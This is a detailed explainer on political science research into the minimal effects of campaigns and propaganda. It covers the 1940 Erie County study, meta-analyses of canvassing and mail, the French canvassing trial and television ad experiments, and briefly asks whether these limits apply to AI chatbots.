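# Minimal effects of political campaigns and propaganda, and whether the same limits bind AI

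## What does it mean to say that persuasion has minimal effects?

In political science and the study of mass communication, the minimal-effects thesis is the claim that campaign messages, news coverage and propaganda seldom change how people vote or what they believe. The original version, which came from American election research of the 1940s, included the claim that such messages mostly strengthen opinions people already hold. Many scholars had given up the thesis by the end of the century, but it returned in the 2010s, when political scientists had enough randomised trials of real campaign methods to test it properly.

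The thesis is that persuasion typically has small effects, not that nothing persuades anybody. It depends a good deal on what researchers measure and whom they compare. It also leaves open why the effects are small, which matters more now that researchers run the same kinds of trial on conversational AI, programs that can argue with a person in writing and answer objections as they arise.

### From fear of propaganda to Erie County

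People feared propaganda well before anyone measured its effects. In 1922, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens in a democracy must judge matters they cannot observe for themselves, which leaves them largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount his argument in *Persuasion* (2009), a survey of the evidence. Between the world wars, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis sent teaching materials to schools and adult classes to help the public spot covert propaganda.

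The political scientist Diana Mutz thinks it is a straw man to say, as histories of the subject often do, that scholars believed the media were all-powerful until data corrected them. Interwar scholars worried about manipulation, she writes in *The Great Divide* (2012), but it is hard to find one who claimed to have evidence of massive effects. The research of the 1940s therefore mostly overturned an assumption.

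That research began with the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, interviewing the same 600 people seven times between May and November. They also interviewed three matched groups of 600 once each during the campaign, to check whether repeated questioning was changing people's answers. The repeated questioning made little difference, according to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983). The study was published in 1944 as *The People's Choice*.

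*Panelové šetření* (Jeřábek 2000), a Czech study of the Erie County research, reports that about half of the voters had picked a side by May and never changed. Another 28% were undecided in May and chose a candidate later. Some 15% wavered, mostly by becoming undecided, and then returned to their first choice. Only 8% switched from one party to the other. The late deciders often voted as their backgrounds predicted. The researchers had scored each person's likely politics from income, religion and whether they lived in town or country. About two-thirds of the late deciders with a Republican profile voted Republican, and about three-quarters of those with a Democratic profile voted Democratic. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues concluded that the campaign had mainly brought out existing leanings, which they called activation, and kept committed voters committed, which they called reinforcement.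 Conversion, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about propaganda, was rare.

The few converts took little interest in the election, and Mutz points out that they had seen and heard so little of the campaign that it is hard to credit it with converting them. Many other people had missed it too. Lowery and De Fleur report that over the last twelve days before the vote, only 54% of respondents had listened to at least one political talk on the radio and only 51% had read at least one front-page campaign story. Earlier in the year, between half and three-quarters had ignored such material. In Erie County, then, few people changed sides and many barely heard the messages, two findings that are easy to confuse.

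Joseph Klapper, who worked at Lazarsfeld's research bureau at Columbia University, built a general account on results like these. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957), he estimated that reinforcement had been about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and reported a ratio of nine to one from a similar study of voters in Elmira, New York, in 1948. He argued that people choose what to read and hear, interpret it to suit themselves and remember the parts they like, while their families and friends, who tend to share their views, reinforce those views. He allowed that people could change their minds where these influences were not working, or were themselves pushing people towards a new opinion.

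Klapper's 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, became the standard statement of the minimal-effects thesis. In it, he concluded that attempts at mass persuasion strengthen the views people already hold more often than they change them. Klapper (1963) wrote more bluntly that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover".

However, Klapper treated "reinforcement" and "constancy of opinion" as the same thing, so a voter counts as reinforced whether she held steady because party speeches had answered her doubts or because she never turned on the radio. The Erie County study also had no comparison group that went through 1940 without a campaign, so nobody could say what the voters would have done without one.

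### Declared dead, then revived

Later critics questioned the methods. Most studies after Erie County asked people how much campaign news they had followed, then checked whether heavy followers had changed their minds more than light ones. But people are bad at reporting how much news they have followed. Iyengar and Simon (2000), in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, argued that campaigns are more potent than most scholars believed and that surveys had hidden this. In one set of experiments they describe, more than half of the participants who had watched a campaign advertisement could not recall it about thirty minutes later. Random error in such reports makes real effects look smaller. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, corrected for it in data from the 1980 presidential campaign and found several strong effects of media exposure, especially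 from television news. The same correction also made people's earlier opinions look much more stable, which makes it hard to read his result as a simple refutation of Klapper.

Mutz is not persuaded by the measurement argument. She replies that survey questions about opinions are just as noisy as those about exposure, and sees no reason why only the exposure questions should cause trouble. The critics have the better argument here, because random error in a measured cause pulls the estimated effect towards zero, while random error in the outcome mostly makes the estimate less precise. Her stronger reply is that surveys with equally poor measures do detect people learning facts from the media.

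Another objection was that opposing campaigns cancel each other out. If both parties advertise with similar skill and similar budgets, each may sway many voters while the vote totals stay the same. The political scientist John Zaller took this argument furthest. As Mutz summarises his view, a candidate who stopped advertising would lose in a landslide. Iyengar and Simon made a similar point about offsetting messages and added that scholars had focused only on persuasion, when campaigns also inform voters, affect turnout and change which issues people use to judge the candidates.

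In a 2015 review, the political scientist Gary Jacobson wrote that the minimal-effects thesis "has not survived". Kalla and Broockman (2017) quote that verdict in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, but argue for reviving a strong version of the thesis. They pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The objection that rival campaigns cancel each other out does not apply in its usual form, because the voters contacted were chosen at random. A rival campaign could not direct its response only at those voters unless it knew who they were.

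The claim they revived is narrower than Klapper's, since it concerns contact and advertising in general elections and leaves out candidates' positions, news coverage and much else. It is also starker, because Klapper thought that campaigns worked by reinforcement, whereas Kalla and Broockman found no clear evidence that contact even brings wavering partisans back to their own party.

### How researchers measure persuasion

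An invented example introduces most of the vocabulary. A campaign tosses a coin for each of 2,000 voters, which happens to split them into two groups of 1,000. It mails a leaflet to one group, called the treated group, and nothing to the other, called the control group. On election day, 62% of the treated group and 60% of the control group vote for the campaign's candidate.

The *average treatment effect* is the difference in the average outcome between the two groups, here 2 *percentage points* (pp). Percentage points measure the change in a share, so the rise from 60% to 62% is 2 pp, even though the candidate's vote grew by about 3%. Some studies, including many on AI, ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and also report shifts on that scale in percentage points. A shift from 50 to 52 there does not mean that two voters in every hundred have changed sides.

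With only 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 2 percentage points. Researchers need very large trials of campaign methods, or must pool many trials, to distinguish a small effect from no effect.

The leaflet trial is a *field experiment*, a randomised trial in real life, where people may throw the leaflet away unread. A *survey experiment* randomises people within a questionnaire, and they have to attend to the message or are paid to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran one in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited people online and had some watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Others discussed the same policy with an AI chatbot, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then answered questions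 about immigration policy, and the researchers asked again five weeks later to measure *decay*, which is how much the effect had faded.

Most field experiments also measure a *marginal effect*, which is what one more message adds to everything people have already heard. If a voter has seen forty advertisements for a candidate, a trial of one extra advertisement measures the effect of the forty-first, which could be zero even if the first few had a large effect. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their trials measure the effect of extra contact while the rest of the campaign continues.

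An average treatment effect counts everyone in the treated group, including people who never saw the message and people who agreed with it all along. To find out how well the message worked on those it could have worked on, economists use the *persuasion rate*, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula, here as a fraction:

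f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here, y is the share of a group that does what the message urges, and e is the share exposed to the message. T and C mark the treated and control groups, and y0 is the share who would have done so without any message.

Suppose that half of the treated group read the leaflet and nobody in the control group did. Then yT − yC is 0.02 and eT − eC is 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.04. Since 60% would have voted for the candidate anyway, 1 − y0 is 0.4, and dividing 0.04 by 0.4 gives a persuasion rate of 10%. In other words, of the 500 people who read the leaflet, 300 would have voted for the candidate anyway, and the leaflet persuaded 20 of the other 200.

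A small average effect can therefore go with a high persuasion rate. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but only 10% of the treated group receive it and 80% of people would vote anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

The calculation assumes that people who read the leaflet are like those who did not, which is doubtful when supporters are the most likely to open it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a formal analysis, shows that this measure often overstates the share of people a message persuades. Published persuasion rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

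The term "persuasion rate" is also slightly misleading, because the formula works for any action, including ones that require no change of mind. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly chose households in New Haven, Connecticut, for visits from canvassers urging them to vote. Turnout rose from 44.8% to 47.2%, although the canvassers reached only 27% of the chosen households. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a persuasion rate of nearly 16% from these figures. But this is *mobilisation*, getting people to act on views they already hold, and it is little evidence of whether the same visit could have turned a Republican into a Democrat. The minimal-effects thesis is about changing minds, so large effects on turnout do not count against it, even though turnout can decide an election.

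### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller, whose cancelling-out argument appears above, also distinguished between *exposure*, which is receiving a political message, and *acceptance*, which is changing one's view because of it. A person can accept or reject a message only after receiving it. Chen and colleagues complain that nearly all research on AI persuasion has studied acceptance and skipped exposure, which campaigns spend heavily to secure.

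A field result on its own often cannot show whether voters are hard to persuade or few of them heard the message. Suppose a campaign wins over two of 100 voters who did not yet support its candidate. Perhaps all 100 heard the message and 98 rejected it, or perhaps only ten heard it and two of them were convinced. The average treatment effect is 2 percentage points in both cases, but the message persuaded 2% of those who heard it in the first case and 20% in the second.

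The small effects have two rival explanations. One is that people resist persuasion. They hold firm opinions, trust their own party, discount what does not fit their views and soon forget the rest, so a more skilful persuader would face the same limits. The other is that the persuaders have been weak or unheard. A leaflet cannot answer a question, a canvasser has a few minutes and a script, and most of the intended audience is doing something else. If that is the main reason, the limits found since 1940 are those of leaflets, broadcasts and hurried conversations, and an AI system that could hold people's attention and answer each objection well might do much better. Both explanations could be partly true, and the evidence has to show how much each contributes, which may differ between a vote in a general election, an unfamiliar policy question and a soldier's decision whether to surrender.

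## How many votes do canvassers, calls and mail change?

Contact from a campaign in the last two months before an American general election changes about one vote in 800, according to Kalla and Broockman's best estimate from 40 existing studies. They treat this effect as zero for practical purposes. They gathered every public study they could find of how real campaigns' visits, calls, mail, leaflets and advertisements affected people's choice of candidate, then asked academic mailing lists and most of the studies' authors what they had missed. Most of the studies were randomised trials. A few relied on natural experiments, in which an accident or administrative rule decides who gets the message.

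Where they could, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect on people the campaign had reached, rather than on everyone on its list. They used the average effect in each study and ignored subgroups that its researchers had singled out after seeing the results.

| Setting | Estimates pooled | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, contact within two months of the vote | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
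| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | 4 | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures (public votes on a proposed law) | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries (a party's contest to pick its candidate) | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the data are also consistent with contact having no effect.

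The figure of one in 800 comes from the top row. At the upper end of that interval, contact would change about one vote in 175. The average may be a little high, because Kalla and Broockman heard of at least five more experiments that found no effect and nobody had written up.

However, the interval is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about conversations. One of the mail experiments that Alan Gerber published in 2004 was so precise that it accounts for about 72% of the weight in the average, according to a recalculation from the published figures. Without it, the average rises to about 0.4 points, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The evidence for an average effect of zero was therefore much stronger for mail than for visits and calls. The eight existing studies of personal contact near an election averaged −2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 1, which is too wide to support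 a firm conclusion.

### Testing a conversation on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community arm of the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions. Working America pays canvassers to go door to door for the candidates it endorses, usually Democrats. Seven of the nine were randomised trials.

Canvassing is hard to test. Most people don't answer the door, so when researchers compare everyone assigned to each group, random variation can easily hide a modest effect. They also can't compare only the people who answered with people nobody visited, because people willing to talk to a stranger may differ from those who aren't.

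The online appendix to Kalla and Broockman explains how they got round this. In August 2016, for example, Working America's polling division wrote to voters in Ohio and invited them to take a paid online survey on political and social questions, without mentioning Working America. The organisation then randomly assigned respondents to one of two kinds of visit. In the first, the canvasser argued for Hillary Clinton for president and Ted Strickland, a Democrat, for the Senate. In the second, a placebo, the canvasser asked people where they got their news. Both visits began the same way, so similar people should have come to the door for each. Canvassers reached 378 people with the political message and 383 with the placebo, and the analysis compared only these two groups. The polling division surveyed them again a few days later and once more on election day.

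The first survey also makes the trial more precise. Most of the variation in how people intend to vote comes from their existing views, which researchers can adjust for if they have each person's earlier answers. In a trial in Washington state, this adjustment cut the standard error, a measure of the random error in an estimate, from 0.131 to 0.047. Without the earlier answers, the researchers would have needed nearly eight times as many respondents to get the same precision.

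Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they supported. They described Working America as independent of any party, then talked about the candidates' records on the issue the voter had named. This is much closer to a real conversation than a leaflet is. In an earlier trial in Ohio, in May and June 2016, some canvassers used a longer script, asking about the voter's experience of the economy and describing their own. The longer script did not do detectably better than the short one, and the two scripts together moved support in the Senate race by less than half a point. But only 384 people answered the follow-up survey, so the trial could have missed an effect of several points.

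### What the nine studies found

The percentage points here are approximate, because Kalla and Broockman converted them from an index that combined voting intentions with ratings of the candidates.

The canvassers did best in Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor in 2015. About a week after the visits, support for their candidate, Jim Kenney, was 11 points higher among people who had heard the political message than among those who had heard the placebo. A survey in the last week of the campaign still put the effect at 9 points, but only 155 people answered it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. That estimate falls to about 1 point without the adjustment for earlier opinions. The trial is good evidence that canvassers can persuade people in a primary, but only weak evidence that the effect lasts.

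In a special election for the Washington state legislature the same year, canvassing initially gained the candidate about 6 points. After the election, the estimated effect was 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the August trial in Ohio, Strickland also gained about 6 points within days but had lost all of it by election day. The same conversations had no detectable effect on support for Clinton at either point. Trials in North Carolina, Florida and Missouri in the autumn of 2016 found no clear effect on the presidential, Senate or governor's races that the canvassers discussed.

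Across the randomised trials that measured votes in the final two months of 2016, the average effect was −0.25 points, give or take about 2. When Kalla and Broockman added their results to the earlier studies of visits and calls, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The new studies made this estimate far more precise, because they contributed about ten times as much statistical information on personal contact in general elections as all the earlier ones combined. Zero is a fair summary of the average, but the data do not rule out a small effect. The top of the interval is one vote for every 60 conversations, which a campaign in a close race would want.

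Poor canvassing is not a convincing explanation. Working America's canvassers had persuaded voters in Philadelphia, and during the 2016 general election they raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points, more than such visits usually do. Rival canvassers had not worn voters out either. In an election-day survey, about a quarter of respondents remembered a campaign visit, while 92% remembered television advertising. Even among people Working America had canvassed, only 38% recalled being contacted in person, so most had forgotten the conversation or did not think of it as campaigning.

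Voters in the doorstep trials almost certainly heard the message, often on an issue they had chosen, and on average it did not change how they voted. Because exposure was so likely, this is stronger evidence that voters resist persuasion than any result for mail. The trials cannot show how well a much better argument would have worked.

### Early contact

Kalla and Broockman describe the immediate effect of early contact as clearly positive, although the confidence interval for their average of 2.13 points includes zero. The low estimates come mostly from one study of several kinds of advertising in a single statewide race. Without that study, the average is 3.16 points, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 4.99. The pooled evidence that early effects fade by election day consists of only four estimates, so the trials that followed up with the same voters are more informative.

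In one of these, the political scientists David Doherty and Scott Adler tested Republican mailers in three state senate races. Mailers sent in August gained 3 points, but the gain had disappeared by October, and a fresh round of the same mailers had no clear effect. The Ohio canvassing for Strickland gained 6 points in late summer, but Kalla and Broockman found no effect from the same programme in the last weeks before the vote.

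A campaign that tests its methods in the spring could therefore be badly misled. In their short guide for practitioners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman warn that tactics that seem to work early usually stop working as the election approaches.

Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, reports a much larger test of early contact, which Barack Obama's re-election campaign ran in January and February 2012, while the Republicans were still choosing their candidate. The campaign matched 750,000 voters in 19 states into pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to a call from a volunteer. The volunteers tried about 345,000 numbers and completed some 55,000 calls. An independent call centre, which did not know there was an experiment, then surveyed members of both groups within two to five days.

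Among people with a preference between Obama and Mitt Romney, 48.1% of those assigned to calls favored Obama, compared with 46.0% of the control group. Only 38% of the survey respondents assigned to a call had taken one, so Nickerson estimates an effect of 5.3 points on those who did. Six to ten weeks later, he estimates the effect at 5 points, about 80% of its original size. But only 2,575 people answered that survey and the standard error was 4.3 points, so the effect could easily have disappeared by then. He found no sign of it at 12 weeks.

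This fits Kalla and Broockman's pattern of early gains that fade, but does not test their claim about the final two months. Nickerson says so, and adds that the voters his callers won over may have gone back to their usual party by November. Nickerson and Rogers had argued earlier, in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (2020), that sizeable persuasive effects are very unlikely in real elections. The Obama campaign took the early result as proof that volunteers could persuade voters, and raised spending on its field programme above the original budget.

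### Primaries and ballot measures

Kalla and Broockman report "clear significant effects" in both primaries and ballot measures. Their pooled estimate for primaries, 4.51 points, does not support this, because its interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42 and includes zero. It averages seven estimates that range from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for a candidate's own visits, and the largest are also the least precise. The more persuasive evidence is a mail experiment that gained 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.2, and the Philadelphia canvass, which is not part of the pooled estimate. Contact probably does work in primaries, but 4.51 points is not a reliable measure of how well.

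The evidence on ballot measures is much firmer. Twelve of the 23 estimates come from one large mail experiment by the political scientists Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton. They randomised whole precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, so they could use official results instead of survey answers. The mail moved the vote by roughly 2 to 3 points on most of the measures, whereas mail has almost no effect in general elections.

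Working America's record shows the same contrast. In 2011, its canvassers in Ohio moved opinion on a ballot measure about collective bargaining by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 10.6. In 2016, its canvassers in Ohio produced no lasting gain in either the presidential or the Senate race.

A 2016 experiment in North Carolina comes even closer to a fair comparison. Canvassers talked with voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left literature on the race for governor and on a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot showed no party. The literature raised support for the favoured judge by about 9 points, and for the Democratic candidate for governor by less than 4, which could have been chance. Some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey, which would inflate both figures. The estimates are also too rough to show that the two effects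 differed.

Since canvassing and mail that fail in general elections work in other elections, poor execution alone cannot explain the failures. The obvious difference is that these other elections lack party labels, which voters usually rely on to tell which side is theirs. But voters also tend to know less about a candidate for a court seat than about a candidate for president, and new information may have more effect when people have little of it.

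Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate these explanations during the 2020 presidential election. In four survey experiments, they showed 113,742 people messages about the candidates, drawn from a set of 291. Messages were more persuasive when they concerned a candidate voters knew less about and when they contained more information. Some messages led people to abandon their own party's candidate. Broockman and Kalla conclude that party loyalty only partly explains why campaign effects are small, and that voters also respond to information roughly as a reasonable person would, giving less weight to what adds little to their knowledge.

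These were survey experiments, so they do not overturn the zero effect found in the field, but they suggest a different explanation for it. If people can desert their party when they learn something new, a campaign may fail near an election mainly because it has nothing new to tell them.

### Exceptions to the zero

Only two of the 40 existing studies found a statistically significant effect close to a general election. In the first, *What Persuades Voters?* (Barton, Castillo and Petrie, 2014), a candidate for a county commission knocked on doors in 2010. The visits raised support by about 21 points, but the confidence interval runs from less than 1 point to 41. Barton and his colleagues argue that voters took a visit as a sign of quality because the candidate had given up time to make it.

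A much larger trial in Italy's 2014 municipal elections was less encouraging. Cantoni and Pons (2020), in *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?*, randomly assigned 26,000 voters to a visit from a city council candidate, a visit from a canvasser for the candidate's list, or no visit. The candidates won votes in the precincts they canvassed, but only from other candidates on the same list. Meeting a candidate may well help voters choose among people on their own side, but this trial gives no evidence that it wins voters from another side. Kalla and Broockman also point out that one person can visit only a limited number of homes.

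In the second study, Rogers and Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group during Oregon's 2008 Senate race. The group first surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. It then sent mail about the senator's record to those voters alone, which shifted their votes by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. The group could tell these voters something new about an issue they cared about and easily understood. But incumbents rarely disagree this much with their own voters, and most people do not answer the kind of survey the group used to find them.

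Working America looked for persuadable voters by running early trials and studying who responded. In a North Carolina leaflet, it attacked the Republican governor for supporting a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use, and blamed the law for costing the state billions of dollars. Black voters moved towards the Democratic candidate and white voters moved away from him. The organisation had not expected this, and it took many white voters off its lists for the rest of the campaign. In Ohio, it spent the last weeks of the campaign on the people it had identified as most persuadable from its August trial.

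In their guide for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman say the targeting brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition, and they credit it with 9.3 votes per 100 in a Senate race elsewhere. They are more cautious in their journal article, which is probably more reliable. There they report an effect of 2.75 points for the presidential race in Ohio, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. The average across the presidential and Senate races in both states was about 0.9 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

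These two late studies were also the only ones of the nine without random assignment. They compared how opinions changed among people who had met a canvasser and people who had not, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Kalla and Broockman warn that all of these exceptions could be flukes. Targeting by experiment is promising, but there is little evidence for it, and few campaigns could afford the early trials.

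### The French exception

The most serious challenge to a general rule of zero effect comes from France. *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (Pons 2018) reports a trial built into François Hollande's successful 2012 presidential campaign. About 80,000 Socialist Party volunteers knocked on five million doors between February and May. Pons randomly assigned precincts to receive visits or not, then compared official vote counts. Party labels were on the ballot and the visits continued until the second round, conditions under which Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts no effect.

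The visits did not affect turnout, but they raised Hollande's share of the vote by 3.24 percentage points in the first round and 2.75 in the second, according to *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Most of the gain came at the expense of Nicolas Sarkozy, the sitting president, and another right-wing candidate. The results surprised Pons, one of the campaign's national directors, who had expected to gain votes by getting left-wing non-voters to the polls.

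The results come from only 791 of the campaign's 3,260 territories, those where canvassers kept to the random assignment. J-PAL reports that with all the territories included, the visits had no significant effect on anything measured. Excluding the other territories is defensible because Pons randomised precincts within each territory, so visited and unvisited precincts should still be comparable where canvassers followed the plan. Including territories where they ignored it would hide a real effect. But the 791 were presumably the better-organised quarter of the campaign, and the average French canvasser may have achieved less.

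How long the effect lasted is also uncertain. In the American Economic Association's interview *Winning votes, one conversation at a time* (2018), Pons says that almost all of it persisted at the parliamentary elections a month later and about half remained after two years. J-PAL's figures seem to show a much steeper fall, with gains of 0.94 and 0.73 points in the two rounds of the parliamentary elections and 0.37 in the European elections of 2014. The two sets of figures were probably calculated differently. Still, any effect that lasts two years is far more durable than those in the American trials, most of which vanished within weeks.

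Pons offers two reasons why France might differ. Most of these voters had never had a canvasser at the door, and he suspects they took the effort as a sign that the candidate was competent and cared what they thought. He also argues, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Door-to-door canvassing campaigns can sway voter decisions*, that French voters are less attached to any one party because they have many to choose from. Door-to-door campaigning has spread widely in France since 2012, so if novelty is the main reason, the effect should shrink as canvassing becomes routine.

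Some evidence supports the argument about party ties. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries that asked the same people how they would vote and, after the election, how they had voted. Between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the last two months before the election. The share who changed their minds during those months was much smaller in the United States than in any other democracy studied, according to *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023), a press release on the research. An American canvasser in October has unusually few undecided people to talk to, so the zero effect may reflect conditions in American general elections more than the limits of doorstep conversations.

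## Do television and online advertisements do better?

Advertisements do a little better than canvassers, whose average effect near a general election is close to zero. A large lead in television advertising shifts a presidential vote by a few tenths of a percentage point, and has a larger effect in contests where voters know less about the candidates. Individual trials of online advertisements have found no clear effect on votes, but most could easily have missed an effect as small as television's in presidential elections.

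### The Texas experiment

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let four political scientists randomly choose where and when its first advertisements would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, report that the trial used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The researchers randomised when television advertising began and how many advertisements ran in each of 18 media markets (areas that receive the same local stations). Every day, interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters and asked about the candidates without mentioning the advertising.

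The main television advertisement contained little information. Perry talked in general terms about the state's recent achievements, said he was proud of Texas and asked viewers whether they were too, over footage of landscapes, schools and doctors' offices. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the heaviest schedule improved Perry's standing against his rivals by about 6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.73 points in the weeks when the advertisements ran. One week later it was −0.17 points, indistinguishable from zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect at any point.

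J-PAL calculates that a shift of 5 points among 14 million Texan voters means persuading 700,000 people. A week of the heaviest advertising schedule cost about $3 million, or less than $5 per person persuaded. But nobody was voting in January, and the effect had vanished before the March primary. The ads improved opinion for only a week, so a campaign that wanted votes would have had to keep paying for them until election day.

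Gerber and colleagues think the speed at which the effect faded is a clue to how the advertisements worked. On one psychological account, people update their judgement of each candidate as they learn things, and keep that judgement after forgetting the facts. On another, called priming, an advertisement briefly makes certain thoughts come to mind more easily. The rapid fading in Texas fits priming better. However, the trial tested one feel-good message in one state, ten months before the general election, so the effect of a more informative advertisement might have lasted longer.

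### Forty-nine presidential advertisements

An average effect could be small or short-lived because researchers tested the wrong message or the wrong people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked into this by repeating the same survey experiment through most of the 2016 presidential campaign. In 29 weeks between March and November, the polling company YouGov recruited a fresh sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, the rest watched an advertisement for car insurance, and everyone then answered questions about the candidates. The series covered 49 campaign advertisements, 59 comparisons and 34,000 people. More than 90% of those who watched a campaign advertisement recalled doing so, so any small effects were not due to people missing the advertisements.

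The average advertisement moved people's opinion of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck then checked whether these averages combined large effects in opposite directions, as would happen if an attack won over independents but annoyed loyal partisans. They found little evidence of this. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and outside groups' advertisements worked about as well as those from the candidates' own campaigns. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, although those inside had already seen far more advertising. When the researchers retested an advertisement in a different month, it worked about as well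 as before, although one of their four analyses suggested that effects shrank as the election approached. Democrats responded more strongly to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, which looks like the reinforcement that Klapper described, but Republicans showed no similar pattern.

The evidence that the effects are uniform is weaker for votes than for opinions. The researchers estimate that the true effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about 2 points around the average of 0.7. If that is right, a few of the 49 advertisements could have moved votes by 4 points, which would be valuable to any campaign. The samples were too small to identify such advertisements or rule them out.

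Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also offer a plausible explanation, selective publication, for why so many earlier scholars believed that persuasion depends on finding the right recipe. If journals had published only the statistically significant results from their series on favourability, readers would have seen one advertisement with a large effect in the intended direction and three that backfired, and would have invented theories to explain the difference. Across all 59 results, most of that variation looks like chance.

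### Choosing the best message

Campaigns now run experiments of this kind themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on the full archive of Swayable, a company that tests video advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning groups. The archive held 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The researchers had every test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold the tests of advertisements that failed.

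The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, when there was no presidential race. In 2020, the average shift was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in down-ballot races (those below the presidency). These figures are changes in how likely people said they were to vote for a candidate, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100. Hewitt and colleagues got similar results when they turned the answers into a simple choice between candidates.

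The standard deviation across advertisements was about half the average effect, so it is common for an advertisement to be 50% better or worse than the typical one. In the 2020 presidential race, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. That estimate comes from about 300,000 people, far more than took part in 2016, and it largely settles the doubt about the earlier study. Presidential advertisements do vary, but ones that shift votes by 4 points must be extremely rare.

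Nobody has found a reliable way to identify the more effective advertisements in advance. Research assistants coded each advertisement for its tone, messenger, emotional appeals, factual content and other features. Hewitt and colleagues then looked for features that predicted success in more than one kind of election. Only one of 39 such comparisons held up. In 2020, "pushy" advertisements did more for a candidate's favourability in both the presidential and the down-ballot races, but this pattern did not hold for votes.

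A campaign can still test several advertisements and run the one that performs best. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of this by simulating a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each survey respondent, and that would win one vote for every $200 of untested advertising. With a budget of $1 million, the campaign would win 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it, an increase of about a third. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it, an increase of about three-fifths. The best policy in the simulation is to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing.

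That is an excellent return on the money, though the effect being multiplied is small. The estimate also assumes that the best advertisement in a survey will keep the same proportional advantage on air, which nobody had tested as far as Hewitt and colleagues knew. Campaigns measure the effect within minutes, and the effect of the top-scoring advertisement might fade faster than that of a duller one.

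The case for tailoring messages to particular audiences is even weaker. If most people respond to an advertisement by about the same amount, a campaign gains little by matching advertisements to viewers, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck advise campaigns to think carefully before paying to do so. Hewitt and colleagues found that independents were somewhat easier to persuade than partisans, so choosing whom to reach may help. Neither study tested advertisements written for narrow psychological types.

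### Television and election results

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, tested whether television advertising changes real votes, using official results from more than 4,500 contests between 2000 and 2018. For each county, they counted how many more advertisements one party aired than the other in the last two months of the campaign.

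Campaigns advertise where they already expect to do well, so simple comparisons can overstate the effect of their ads. In presidential races, a simple comparison of counties suggests that a lead of 100 airings adds 0.158 points to a candidate's share of the vote. The estimate falls to 0.027 points once the researchers account for each county's usual politics and for trends in its state.

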